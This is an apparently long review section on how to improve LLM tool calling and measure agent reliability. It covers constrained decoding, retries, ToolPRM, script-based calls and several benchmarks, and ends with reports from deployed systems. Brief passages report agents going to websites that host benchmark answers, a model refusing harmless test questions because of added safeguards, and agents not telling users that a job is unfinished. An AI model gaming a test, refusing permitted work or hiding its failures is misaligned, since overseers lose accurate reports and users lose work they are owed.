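### Losing the option to decline

Restricting a model to a list of permitted tool names can also make it worse at recognizing when to call no tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 200 requests in English and Korean, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without. The mask allowed the ten names and the word "None", so the models could still decline.

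Models chose tools better with masked answers than with free answers in every combination of model and language. They were clearly worse at declining in four of the six combinations, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly better in none. Constrained decoding also stops the model after one line, and this limit caused part of the loss. To separate the two effects, Lee also tested one-line answers without the mask. For the 0.6B model in English, adding the mask to one-line answers raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% and lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. In Korean, the mask raised refusals by 19.5 points, nearly offsetting the 20 points lost to the length limit.

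Most of the refusals the mask added replaced unreadable output. At 4B, the mask still reduced correct refusals in English, from 57.0% to 48.2%. A developer who tests only requests that need a tool would see the improvement and miss this loss.

### The cost of a required format

Developers have long suspected that requiring a format also makes models reason worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it by masking. In tests of six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format.

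Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and free output from eleven open models with 1.7B to 32B parameters, using the same prompt and format for both. Masked output was consistently at least as accurate. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came when the constraint also included a fact about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. A harness could apply this idea by allowing only the reservation numbers that belong to the traveller. However, the study covered mathematics and letter puzzles with simple formats and did not test tool calls.

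These results seem to conflict with a test in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), in which a 1.5B model made tool calls to schedule meetings. When the prompt merely requested JSON, all the calls were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the schema, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the failures involved the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

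Masking blocks only invalid tokens, so by itself it should hardly change the output of a model whose calls are already valid. The enforced mode therefore probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the prompt, the order of the fields or the permitted spacing. The validity figures did not reveal the problem, so developers have reason to recheck the contents of calls after turning on a constraint.

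Forcing an immediate call can hurt performance even more, because the model has no room to reason first. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, but only 10% when it had to submit the answer through a forced function call, where it generally wrote the arguments without any working. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt demanded a long JSON answer, largely because it ran out of space, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Letting the weaker models reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Tool calls whose arguments need calculation carry the same risk, so developers should let the model reason before the constraint applies.

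Masking can also slow a model down, though how much depends on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that answers took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with masking, while the faster program in Chavan's test reduced speed by less than 4% for most models.

### Checking a call and asking again

A harness can also let the model write freely and then check the result. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) gives code for a typical loop, which sends schema errors back to the model and allows up to three retries. Unlike a mask, such a loop can also use errors that the function reports, but it can't correct errors that pass every check, as the retry formula shows.

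The error message affects how much retries help. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), agents given only raw error output stopped improving after the fourth attempt. With messages that gave the location of the failure, what the checker found and the expected result, Llama kept improving up to the sixth. Ordinary prose with the same information worked almost as well as JSON, so the information mattered more than its format.

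*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studied tools whose interfaces had changed. Its harness sends the model a detailed error report and allows one repair, restricted to the tool that the model first named. Most of the benefit came from combining the report with the restriction. But if the model first named an unsuitable tool from the list, the restriction means that the repair can produce a valid call to that same unsuitable tool.

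### Scoring a call as the model writes it

A learned checker can look for errors that break no rule. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, trained a 3B model to judge first a call's function name, then each argument with its value, and finally the whole call. To make the training examples, they had other models write calls and compared each part with the known correct answer. They also replaced function and argument names with random strings, so the checker had to rely on the descriptions.

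The checker then guides a search. Suppose the model has written `update_reservation_flights` and the reservation number, and the next argument is the cabin. The model proposes several continuations, the checker estimates the probability that each is correct, and the harness keeps only the few with the highest estimates before going on to the next argument. Lin and colleagues found that generating many continuations and keeping few worked better. A call with the wrong function name stays wrong whatever follows, whereas in mathematics a model can correct an earlier mistake in a later sentence.

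Tests of the method used Hammer, a family of models tuned for function calling. The table shows average accuracy on part of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Hammer size | Alone | Majority vote | With ToolPRM | Errors removed by ToolPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.6% | 16% |
| 3B | 86.9% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 15% |
| 7B | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.5% | 8% |

The gain shrank from 2.8 points to 0.9 as the model grew. Majority voting slightly lowered the two larger models' scores, probably because sampling with more randomness introduced errors that voting could not remove.

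Lin and colleagues point out that ToolPRM brought the 1.5B model to about the level of the 3B model. But the checker is also a 3B model. A developer with enough memory for both could run the plain 3B model instead, which scored 1.3 points higher on this test and needed no search. ToolPRM is easier to justify when the developer already uses the best model available and can use more compute at inference.

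### Scripts in place of structured calls

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary structured calls on 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, using 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. For the programmatic calls, they turned each schema into a Python function, and the model had to write a program that called the right functions with the right arguments.

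Scripts matched or beat structured calls in 11 of the 14 models. These are eight of the results:

| Model | Structured calls | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% |
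| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points because of one formatting error. They wrote the two characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, although the prompt specified real line breaks, so Python rejected any script with more than one line. A harness that converted the characters might have made many of these scripts run, but Patel and colleagues scored them as complete failures.

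These failures lower the average for scripts to 77.0%, below the 78.6% for structured calls. Without the three models, scripts average 82.3% and structured calls 78.0%. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, but the models' dates only loosely fit that explanation. GPT-5-nano did not make the newline error, even though it is older and smaller than GPT-5.4-mini. A particular training run could explain the error better than age or size.

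Part of the gain in the newest models may come from the scoring. The tools only returned their arguments, and the scorer compared those arguments with a reference, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A correct value in different words therefore counted as wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol scored almost 10 points below GPT-4o on structured calls, which is unlikely to reflect a real difference in ability, and scripts only brought it level with GPT-4o. GPT-5.6-Sol may write values closer to the expected form when it writes code.

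Three smaller tests covered situations where scripts should have an advantage. The first had 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with scripts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%, and only half of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as without them. The chains were also unusual. In one, the model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side length of a square. The function could not return the circumference, so the model calculated it in its own script. A model cannot calculate a fare or an account balance that only a tool can supply, so the test provides little evidence about passing real results between tools.

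In the second test, models had to make between 7 and 48 independent calls at once. Most did this perfectly with either structured calls or scripts, but GPT-5's score rose from 71.9% with structured calls to 96.9% with scripts. In further trials, Claude Sonnet 5 made every structured call in batches of up to 70 but failed completely in a batch of 100, while a script still covered all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no such limit up to 100 calls. A loop in a program is the same length for 10 items as for 100, whereas a model has to write out structured calls one by one.

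The third test, with 31 tasks, added unrelated tools until the prompt held 128 schemas. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points for structured calls and rose by 5.5 for scripts, so Patel and colleagues call scripts more robust to long tool lists. But structured calls were still more accurate with the long list, at 81.3% against 78.1%, because scripts had started from a much lower score.

### Attending to the right tool and choosing another

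Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested whether models choose the wrong tool from a long list because they overlook the right one. Chen measured attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier part of the text influences the next token. Three open models chose among several tools on 300 Berkeley tasks each and made 198 wrong choices. In 80% of these, the correct tool's description received more attention than any other, compared with 21% expected by chance.

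Chen then added a constant to the model's attention scores for the correct tool's description. This corrected 91% of the wrong choices and made 3% of the right ones wrong. Putting the correct tool first in the prompt corrected only 18% of the wrong choices, and listing it twice corrected 17%. So the models had mostly found the right description, and the errors came from how they used that information to choose.

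The same intervention changed tool choice in ten models with 3B to 32B parameters. One was xLAM-2 8B, which its developers had trained for tool use, so such training does not remove the effect. The intervention had no effect on an eleventh model, Phi-3.5, because its software ignored the change.

The intervention needs the correct answer in advance, so it helps locate a cause but can't be used to fix an agent. The boosted text also included the tool's name, which the model could copy. When Chen boosted only the rest of the description, the change corrected 44% of the wrong choices but made 39% of the right ones wrong.

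The way the experiment selected tools also caused many of the errors. It calculated how likely a model was to write each listed tool name and picked the most likely one, which was the right tool 78.0% of the time. When the models wrote their calls normally, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time.

Chen also built a version that does not need the correct answer. When the model is unsure, this version picks whichever of the model's three most likely tools receives the most attention. This raised the accuracy of tool names by 11.9 points under the experiment's method but did not clearly improve complete calls. Forcing the chosen name into the output made the arguments worse, even when the name was correct, apparently because it disrupted the model's usual call format. Giving the name as a hint added 1.8 points, which could be chance. In a multi-turn test, the method lowered accuracy by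 27 points.

*Brief Is Better* found a similar problem with forced function names. After brief reasoning, its constrained 7B model always chose the right function but still failed 36.5% of the tasks, entirely because of incorrect arguments.

### Long tool lists

A harness can use tool retrieval to shorten the list of tools it gives the model. A search program compares the request with all the available tools and passes on only a few. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates on ToolBench, a benchmark with thousands of real functions, generally rise with the size and variety of the tool set, so a shorter list should help.

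But the search has to find the right tool. Liang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B, with and without distractors, suggest that a search returning a single tool would improve the untuned model's results if it found the right one more than about 70% of the time. The tuned model coped much better with the full list, so the search would have to be right about 97% of the time, assuming the same accuracy on the short list. An imperfect search is therefore less useful for better models, at least while the full list fits in the prompt.

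Making the model search for tools itself can be much worse. Patel and colleagues also had models find the tools by looking through files. Average accuracy was 54% when the files held only the relevant tools and 22% when they held all 128. This result comes from one design and 31 tasks, and a good search program might do far better.

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026) instead divides a long list of tools into parts, so that no tool is lost. It collects possible calls, discards any with unknown names, missing arguments or wrong types, and retries if necessary. These checks reject invented tools, but several valid calls may remain, and the system must still work out which one the user wanted.

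### Dividing planning from call writing

A developer can also have one model decide what to do and another write the call, so that the first can reason freely and only the second has to follow the schema. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a form of this on mathematics and logic problems. A model writes an unconstrained draft, and then the same model or another writes the final answer under a constraint, with the draft in its prompt. On school mathematics, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1B model, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5B model. Some pairs of models beat a larger single model under the same constraint.

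The benefit may be smaller for tool calls, because the hard part is often in details that a draft leaves out. If the draft says to "move the return flight to the next day", the second model still has to work out the date. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) found that even with a correct plan, small models often wrote invalid calls that had missing fields or values of the wrong type. Its harness checks each call before running it and repairs rejected calls separately, so one bad call doesn't disrupt the rest of the plan. So a small model that only writes calls still needs a constraint or a validator.

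### Which gains shrink as models improve

The changes remove different errors, and some can add new ones.

| Change | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Malformed calls, invented tools and fields, wrong types | Leaves wrong values and unsuitable listed tools; can reduce refusals |
| Validation and retry | The same, plus errors that the function reports | Leaves errors that no check detects |
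| ToolPRM | Some wrong tools and values | Leaves errors that the checker misjudges |
| Scripts | Calls missing from large batches | Leaves wrong values; adds programming errors |
| Tool retrieval | Confusion with irrelevant tools | Adds failures when the search misses the right tool |
| Reasoning or drafting before the call | Wrong values that come from answering too soon | Leaves misreadings in the reasoning or draft |

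Correcting the format of tool calls helps small models most. In Chavan's test, masking raised Qwen3's accuracy by 7 points at 0.6B but did not raise it at 4B. Prejzner's output repair likewise helped a 7B model but not the 11B model from which it was derived. A small average gain can still matter on long tasks. Newer models can also get worse at a particular schema, as Ronacher found with two recent Claude models, and strictly enforcing the schema protects against that.

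Other changes help only once the model is good enough to use them. Scripts require the model to program reliably, so they hurt GPT-4o and helped GPT-5.6-Sol. Maekawa and colleagues' running list of known values helped GPT-5 but hardly helped two weaker models. A developer who moves to a stronger model should therefore retest each part of the harness, because some parts may no longer be needed and others may start to help.

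ToolPRM did least to correct wrong argument values. On a second benchmark, it raised the argument score by 2.0 points for the 1.5B model, 0.3 for the 3B model and 0.7 for the 7B model. With ToolPRM, the 7B model still scored 65.3 on arguments, compared with 81.4 on choosing the right function.

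## Benchmark records of released models

A developer who does not want to train a model or redesign a harness can wait for the next release. Benchmark records show how much successive releases have improved, and they cover the models people use. But "scale" in these records mostly means model generation, so they cannot isolate the effect of size.

### Fifteen models and five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 research questions from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and reading files, and handled 26 airline requests from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

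Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with random sampling turned off where the company allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with random tool faults, with renamed fields and reformatted data, and with instructions that GPT-4o had rewritten to read like a hurried user's, including typos. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

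The overall reliability score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1. Consistency measures whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual results. Robustness is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers report safety separately because a rare disaster would barely show in an average.

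Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were much more accurate, but their reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench's simulated airline less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Many models still did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

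The paper cautiously infers that reliability may need "targeted attention beyond capability scaling alone". The tracker's text predicts more firmly that scaling alone will not solve the problem. It argues that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their behaviour varies more from run to run.

### Accuracy inside the reliability score

Among the tracker's 15 agents, those with higher accuracy also tend to have higher reliability scores, with a correlation of about 0.92. A ten-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 0.026 in reliability, which looks small. Both the correlation and the small gain are hard to interpret because of the formulas used to calculate the reliability score.

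Outcome consistency, the part of the score that is closest to pass^k, has the formula

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. But the formula is symmetrical, so one success in five also gives 0.36, and no successes give 1. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in half its attempts has fallen from perfect consistency to none.

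This can make weak models look consistent. The tracker's four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, but the least accurate agent ranks fifth, with a score of 0.80. The researchers note this effect on GAIA's harder questions, where some models became more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

Predictability has the opposite bias. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it were right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, although its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. The tracker's agents scored between 0.43 and 0.84. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the first and last agents,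 so the strong correlation between reliability and accuracy comes partly from how predictability is calculated.

A separate measure avoids this bias. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent was one of the two lowest, at 0.54, so its confidence would hardly help an operator decide which results to check. This is better evidence that reliability can lag behind accuracy than the overall score is.

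Most agents also scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults, which the harness introduced in 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, however, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. If the real code works the same way, only about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures, and high scores are weak evidence that the agent can recover.

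None of these results isolates the effect of model size. The researchers sorted the models into efficient, frontier and reasoning tiers, and the companies do not publish parameter counts. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that larger models were more reliable on average. Both can be true because consistency is only a third of the reliability score. The researchers call for studies that control for model size, training data and harness.

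### The argument from perfect accuracy

People who expect scaling to work can object that reliability needs no separate attention, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. In an appendix, the Princeton researchers accept this only for agents with perfect accuracy. They say current agents are far from that, and the gap is likely to persist because developers will keep writing harder benchmarks. They add that two equally accurate agents can still differ in how predictable their failures are.

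This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it does not show that scaling leaves reliability unchanged. A model whose success rate on every task rises from 80% to 95% also becomes more consistent.

The dispute is then about how much accuracy is enough and how fast models will reach it. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track for that. The most accurate agent in the tracker failed in a fifth of its attempts, which is 200 times the failure rate at 99.9% accuracy.

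Rabanser and colleagues also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If so, steady effort would still keep dividing the error rate by ten, which is the kind of progress required for task length to keep doubling in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they may be wrong about the pace.

### Solving a task once and solving it three times

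Toolathlon makes it simpler to compare capability with consistency, because each model attempts each task three times. Its 108 tasks use real software, such as email, spreadsheets and an online shop (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Tool Decathlon*). In one task, the agent must find students' programs in an inbox, run each student's latest submission and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. A script then checks the final state.

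In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), Wilson Y. Lee reanalysed the Toolathlon runs of 22 models. The table covers nine of them. "Mixed" is the share of tasks a model completed at least once that it also failed at least once. The last column gives outcome consistency, calculated from the same results with Princeton's formula.

| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed | Outcome consistency |
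|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% | 52% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.8% | 25.3% | 6.3% | 75% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 46.0% | 18.0% | 61% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 22.2% | 49% | 0.81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.9% | 41.7% | 17.6% | 58% | 0.79 |
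| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% | 61% | 0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 47% | 0.76 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most consistent model in the table by Princeton's formula because it failed all three runs on 92% of its tasks. It solved no task in all three runs, while Claude 4.5 Opus solved 30.6% of them in all three. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, is much more informative for an operator who needs tasks completed.

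The mixed share falls from 100% for the weakest of the 22 models to 47% for the strongest, which is partly evidence against Lee's conclusion that capability scaling alone cannot make agents reliable. Some of that fall is automatic, because a model with a higher chance of success on each task will more often succeed three times in a row. People who favour scaling expect reliability to improve in just this way.

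The number of tasks with mixed results does not shrink in the same way. They were 7.6% of all tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A stronger model can reliably do some tasks that a weaker model can't, but it succeeds at others only sometimes. Its users may therefore meet more unpredictable results, because a weak model fails at those tasks so consistently that nobody would give them to it.

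Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1's average success was almost the same as GPT-5's, but it solved 22.2% of tasks in all three runs, up from 18.0%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average was nearly nine points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, but its share of tasks with mixed results was slightly larger. With 108 tasks and three runs, chance could explain either result. If the differences are real, a new generation can become more consistent without becoming more capable, which would suggest that training is a likelier cause than size.

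Most failed runs came from tasks that the model failed every time, so inconsistency was not the main reason for failure either. Lee's data cover 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs each. The model failed all three runs in 65.0% of pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5% and had mixed results in 22.5%. The pairs without a success therefore account for about 85% of all failed runs. Three runs cannot separate an impossible task from one that a model solves occasionally, but greater consistency alone would have left most failures in place for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

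### How successful and failed runs differ

When the same model both solves and fails the same task, neither its size nor its training can explain the difference. Lee compared the tools used in such runs. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, then measured each run's overlap with that list as the number of tools in both divided by the number in either.

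Successful runs overlapped slightly more, by 0.06 on average, which corresponds to a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher. The gap was too small to detect in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it as well. In one example, two runs of GLM-4.6 began with the same five steps. The successful run then finished the task, while the other fetched a web page and made 32 more calls to tools outside the list without writing the required file.

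Lee interprets this as drift that causes failure, with early errors making later ones more likely. But an obstacle may cause an agent both to try unusual tools and to fail. A failing run may also never reach the tools needed for the last steps, which would lower its overlap even without drift. Lee concedes that an unmeasured factor could cause both the unusual calls and the failure.

The proposed remedy is to have the harness restart a run at the three-quarter mark if its overlap is in the lowest third. Lee calculates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming a restarted run uses tools as a successful one does. Nobody has tested the restart, and it would be risky for an agent that has already sent emails or changed records.

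### Tool-call errors that matter for success

Toolathlon also records how often tool calls fail in realistic software. Li and colleagues distinguish calls to nonexistent tools from errors that occur when a real tool runs, for example because of a wrong argument or a missing resource. The leading models rarely invented tool names. All 17 models in the original study produced some errors when tools ran, but models with more of these errors did not have clearly lower overall success. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn how a tool works from an error message.

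Within a single model, however, runs with a call error usually succeeded less often than runs without one. The two findings are compatible because a capable model may explore more and cause more errors but recover from most of them. The rate of failed calls alone is therefore a poor way to rank models.

The longest tasks were not reliably the hardest. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns that models took. Success rates were highest in the group with the fewest turns, but the other two groups did not clearly differ, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group. One likely reason is that models often stopped before looking at everything they needed. Very long tool results appeared in roughly 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often when they received one.

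More inference compute did not help in this test. GPT-5 completed 30.6% of tasks at its normal setting and 29.0% when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning is of little use to an agent that has not opened the right file.

### Faults that an agent has to diagnose

The near-perfect fault scores in Princeton's tests look very different beside those of Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*. They wrote 1,106 tasks with working tools and then damaged the tools in one of five ways:

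- the tool no longer matches its description, for example because a field has a new name;
- software between the agent and the tool drops or changes an argument;
- the tool crashes or times out;
- the result arrives in an unexpected form, for example with added units;
- two sources disagree or one is incomplete.

Every damaged task could still be solved in at least one way, such as trying again, using another tool or checking a second source. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0% and Kimi K2.6 21.2%. The models did best when results came in an unexpected form, averaging 58%, and worst when arguments were dropped or altered, averaging 26%.

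The results probably differ from Princeton's because the faults were different. A timeout is obvious, and repeating the call often fixes it, especially if the harness does the repeating. When intermediate software silently drops an argument, the agent first has to detect that a plausible result is wrong.

A further experiment by Tian and colleagues, who gave five models 200 of the tasks under several conditions, supports this explanation. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 points higher with undamaged tools, so the faults caused a large share of the failures. When the researchers briefly told models that had failed what was wrong with the tools, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with the hint and 53.5% with the extra rounds.

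The models could therefore recover from many faults once they knew about them. After the first failed response, they most often called the same tool again, but stronger models did not do this consistently more or less than weaker ones. Recovery depended on whether the model's next step suited the fault. A harness could supply part of the missing diagnosis by comparing each result with the tool's documented format, though it could not easily detect a contradiction between two well-formed sources.

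Tian and colleagues also conclude that parameter scaling alone cannot produce this kind of robustness, but their evidence is thin. They cite a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters that scored 37.2%, below the 40.3% of an older Qwen3 model with 30 billion. This comparison can't show much about size because the models are nearly the same size, both use only about 3 billion parameters for any one token, and they belong to different generations. Turning on reasoning raised the 35B model's score to 41.9%, which is a cleaner comparison but concerns training and inference compute rather than parameter count. The closed models in the study have no published sizes.

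### Comparing the newest models

By late 2026, the strongest models were far ahead of most of those in the repeated-run studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, along with new records in computer and browser use. OpenAI credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so we cannot tell from its results how much a larger size contributed. Scores near 100% also leave little room to measure improvement in the next model.

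CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) lists the results companies reported for their own models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real tool servers. In June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2%. CodingFleet warns against comparing scores across companies, since each used its own harness.

The leaderboard includes an example of how test setup affects scores. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, measured GLM-5.2 at 77.0%, 0.8 points behind Opus 4.8 in the same evaluation. Opus 4.8 must therefore have scored 77.8% there, 4.4 points lower than in Anthropic's own test. This difference between test setups is four times the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

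Faults in a harness can distort scores in either direction. While finalizing their study, Princeton researchers found that a missing software component had made their agents fail every GAIA task with an Excel file. They also found many cases where an agent went straight to a website that hosts the benchmark's answers. They fixed the software fault and blocked common sites of this kind. Stricter scoring can even make a better model look worse, as in Patel and colleagues' test, where structured calls scored 81.9% with GPT-4o and 72.2% with GPT-5.6-Sol.

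A product's score may not belong to a single model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards can make a model refuse harmless test questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the earlier Fable 5 refused questions, the testing company Vals AI passed them to Opus 4.8. The pair scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions, but the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The overall index hardly changed, so an average could easily hide the effect.

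Inference compute also varies. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on its general index, with 65 points against a median of 40. The model generated 275 million tokens to reach that score, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million, and took about 44 minutes per task. Some of its lead may come from longer reasoning, which a developer could also use with a smaller model.

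Open models with known sizes allow a fairer comparison. *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* tested four of them in one harness on multi-step tool tasks. Three were Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, and the fourth was GLM-5.2 with 744 billion. The number of parameters used for each token ranged from 3 billion in the smallest model to 40 billion in the largest. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 17.3% to 45.6%. GLM-5.2 also differs from the others in developer and training, so only the Qwen models provide much evidence about the effect of size, and even they may have received different post-training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models have stopped getting better at using tools.

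An agent with a higher success rate may still not tell the user about its remaining failures. For example, when a missing file prevents an agent from finishing a job, the tool normally returns an error message, which makes this one of the easier failures to detect. But if the agent does not pass that message on, the user is not told that the job is unfinished.

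## Reports from deployed systems

Unlike benchmark researchers, who choose their tasks in advance and record every attempt, developers of working products usually write about tool calls because something has broken. Their reports can establish that a failure exists, and sometimes what stops it, even when it appears only in long sessions that no benchmark includes. But they seldom give the number of successful calls, so they rarely show how common a failure is. They are even less informative about the effect of model size, because developers change models, prompts and software together.

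### Invented fields in Pi's edit calls

The two Claude models that Ronacher found adding invented fields were running in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Its creator, Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, describes a deliberately small harness that validates tool calls. To edit a file, the model gives its path and a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text. In simplified form, a failing call looked like this:

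```
edit(
  path  = "some/file.py",
  edits = [{oldText: "...", newText: "...", requireUnique: true}]
)
```

Pi's schema has no `requireUnique` field. Other calls contained `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost`, or an empty second pair, `oldText2` and `newText2`. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte, so a harness that ignored unknown fields would have made the right edit.

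The failure depended on context. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When Ronacher continued that session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which apparently applies constrained decoding on Anthropic's servers, eliminated the errors in his runs.

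The 20% comes from a session chosen for its failures, so it does not estimate Opus 4.8's overall failure rate. Ronacher saw no invented fields from the OpenAI coding models he tried, but he does not say how many trials he ran on these or on the older Claude models. He left out Anthropic's Fable because he could not rule out that the company would silently pass his requests to Opus.

Pi's developers had already changed this tool once to prevent malformed calls. It used to accept either a single replacement or a list. According to Pi's release notes for version 0.63.2, mixing the two formats caused invalid calls, so the developers kept only the list. Version 0.64.0, which pi-mono's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 29 March, converts calls from older sessions to the list format before checking them. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 later added fields to this list.

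### The forgiving-harness hypothesis

Ronacher's explanation starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its source is not public, but he examined the compressed code that runs on users' computers. That code retries malformed calls, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters, accepts several names for the same field and silently drops fields it does not recognise.

If Anthropic trains its models with rewards in this harness or a similar one, training would do little to discourage invented fields. A call with an invented field would still edit the file, so the model could still complete the task and receive its reward.

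Such training might also tie the model to one tool's input format. Claude Code's edit tool takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag called `replace_all`, with no nested list. Ronacher guesses that Opus 4.8 has learned to expect one optional field in an edit but hasn't learned a name for it in Pi's format, so it makes up a different name each time. Consistent with this guess, the invented fields appear just after the model has finished a replacement text of several hundred tokens, when it must either close the entry or add another field.

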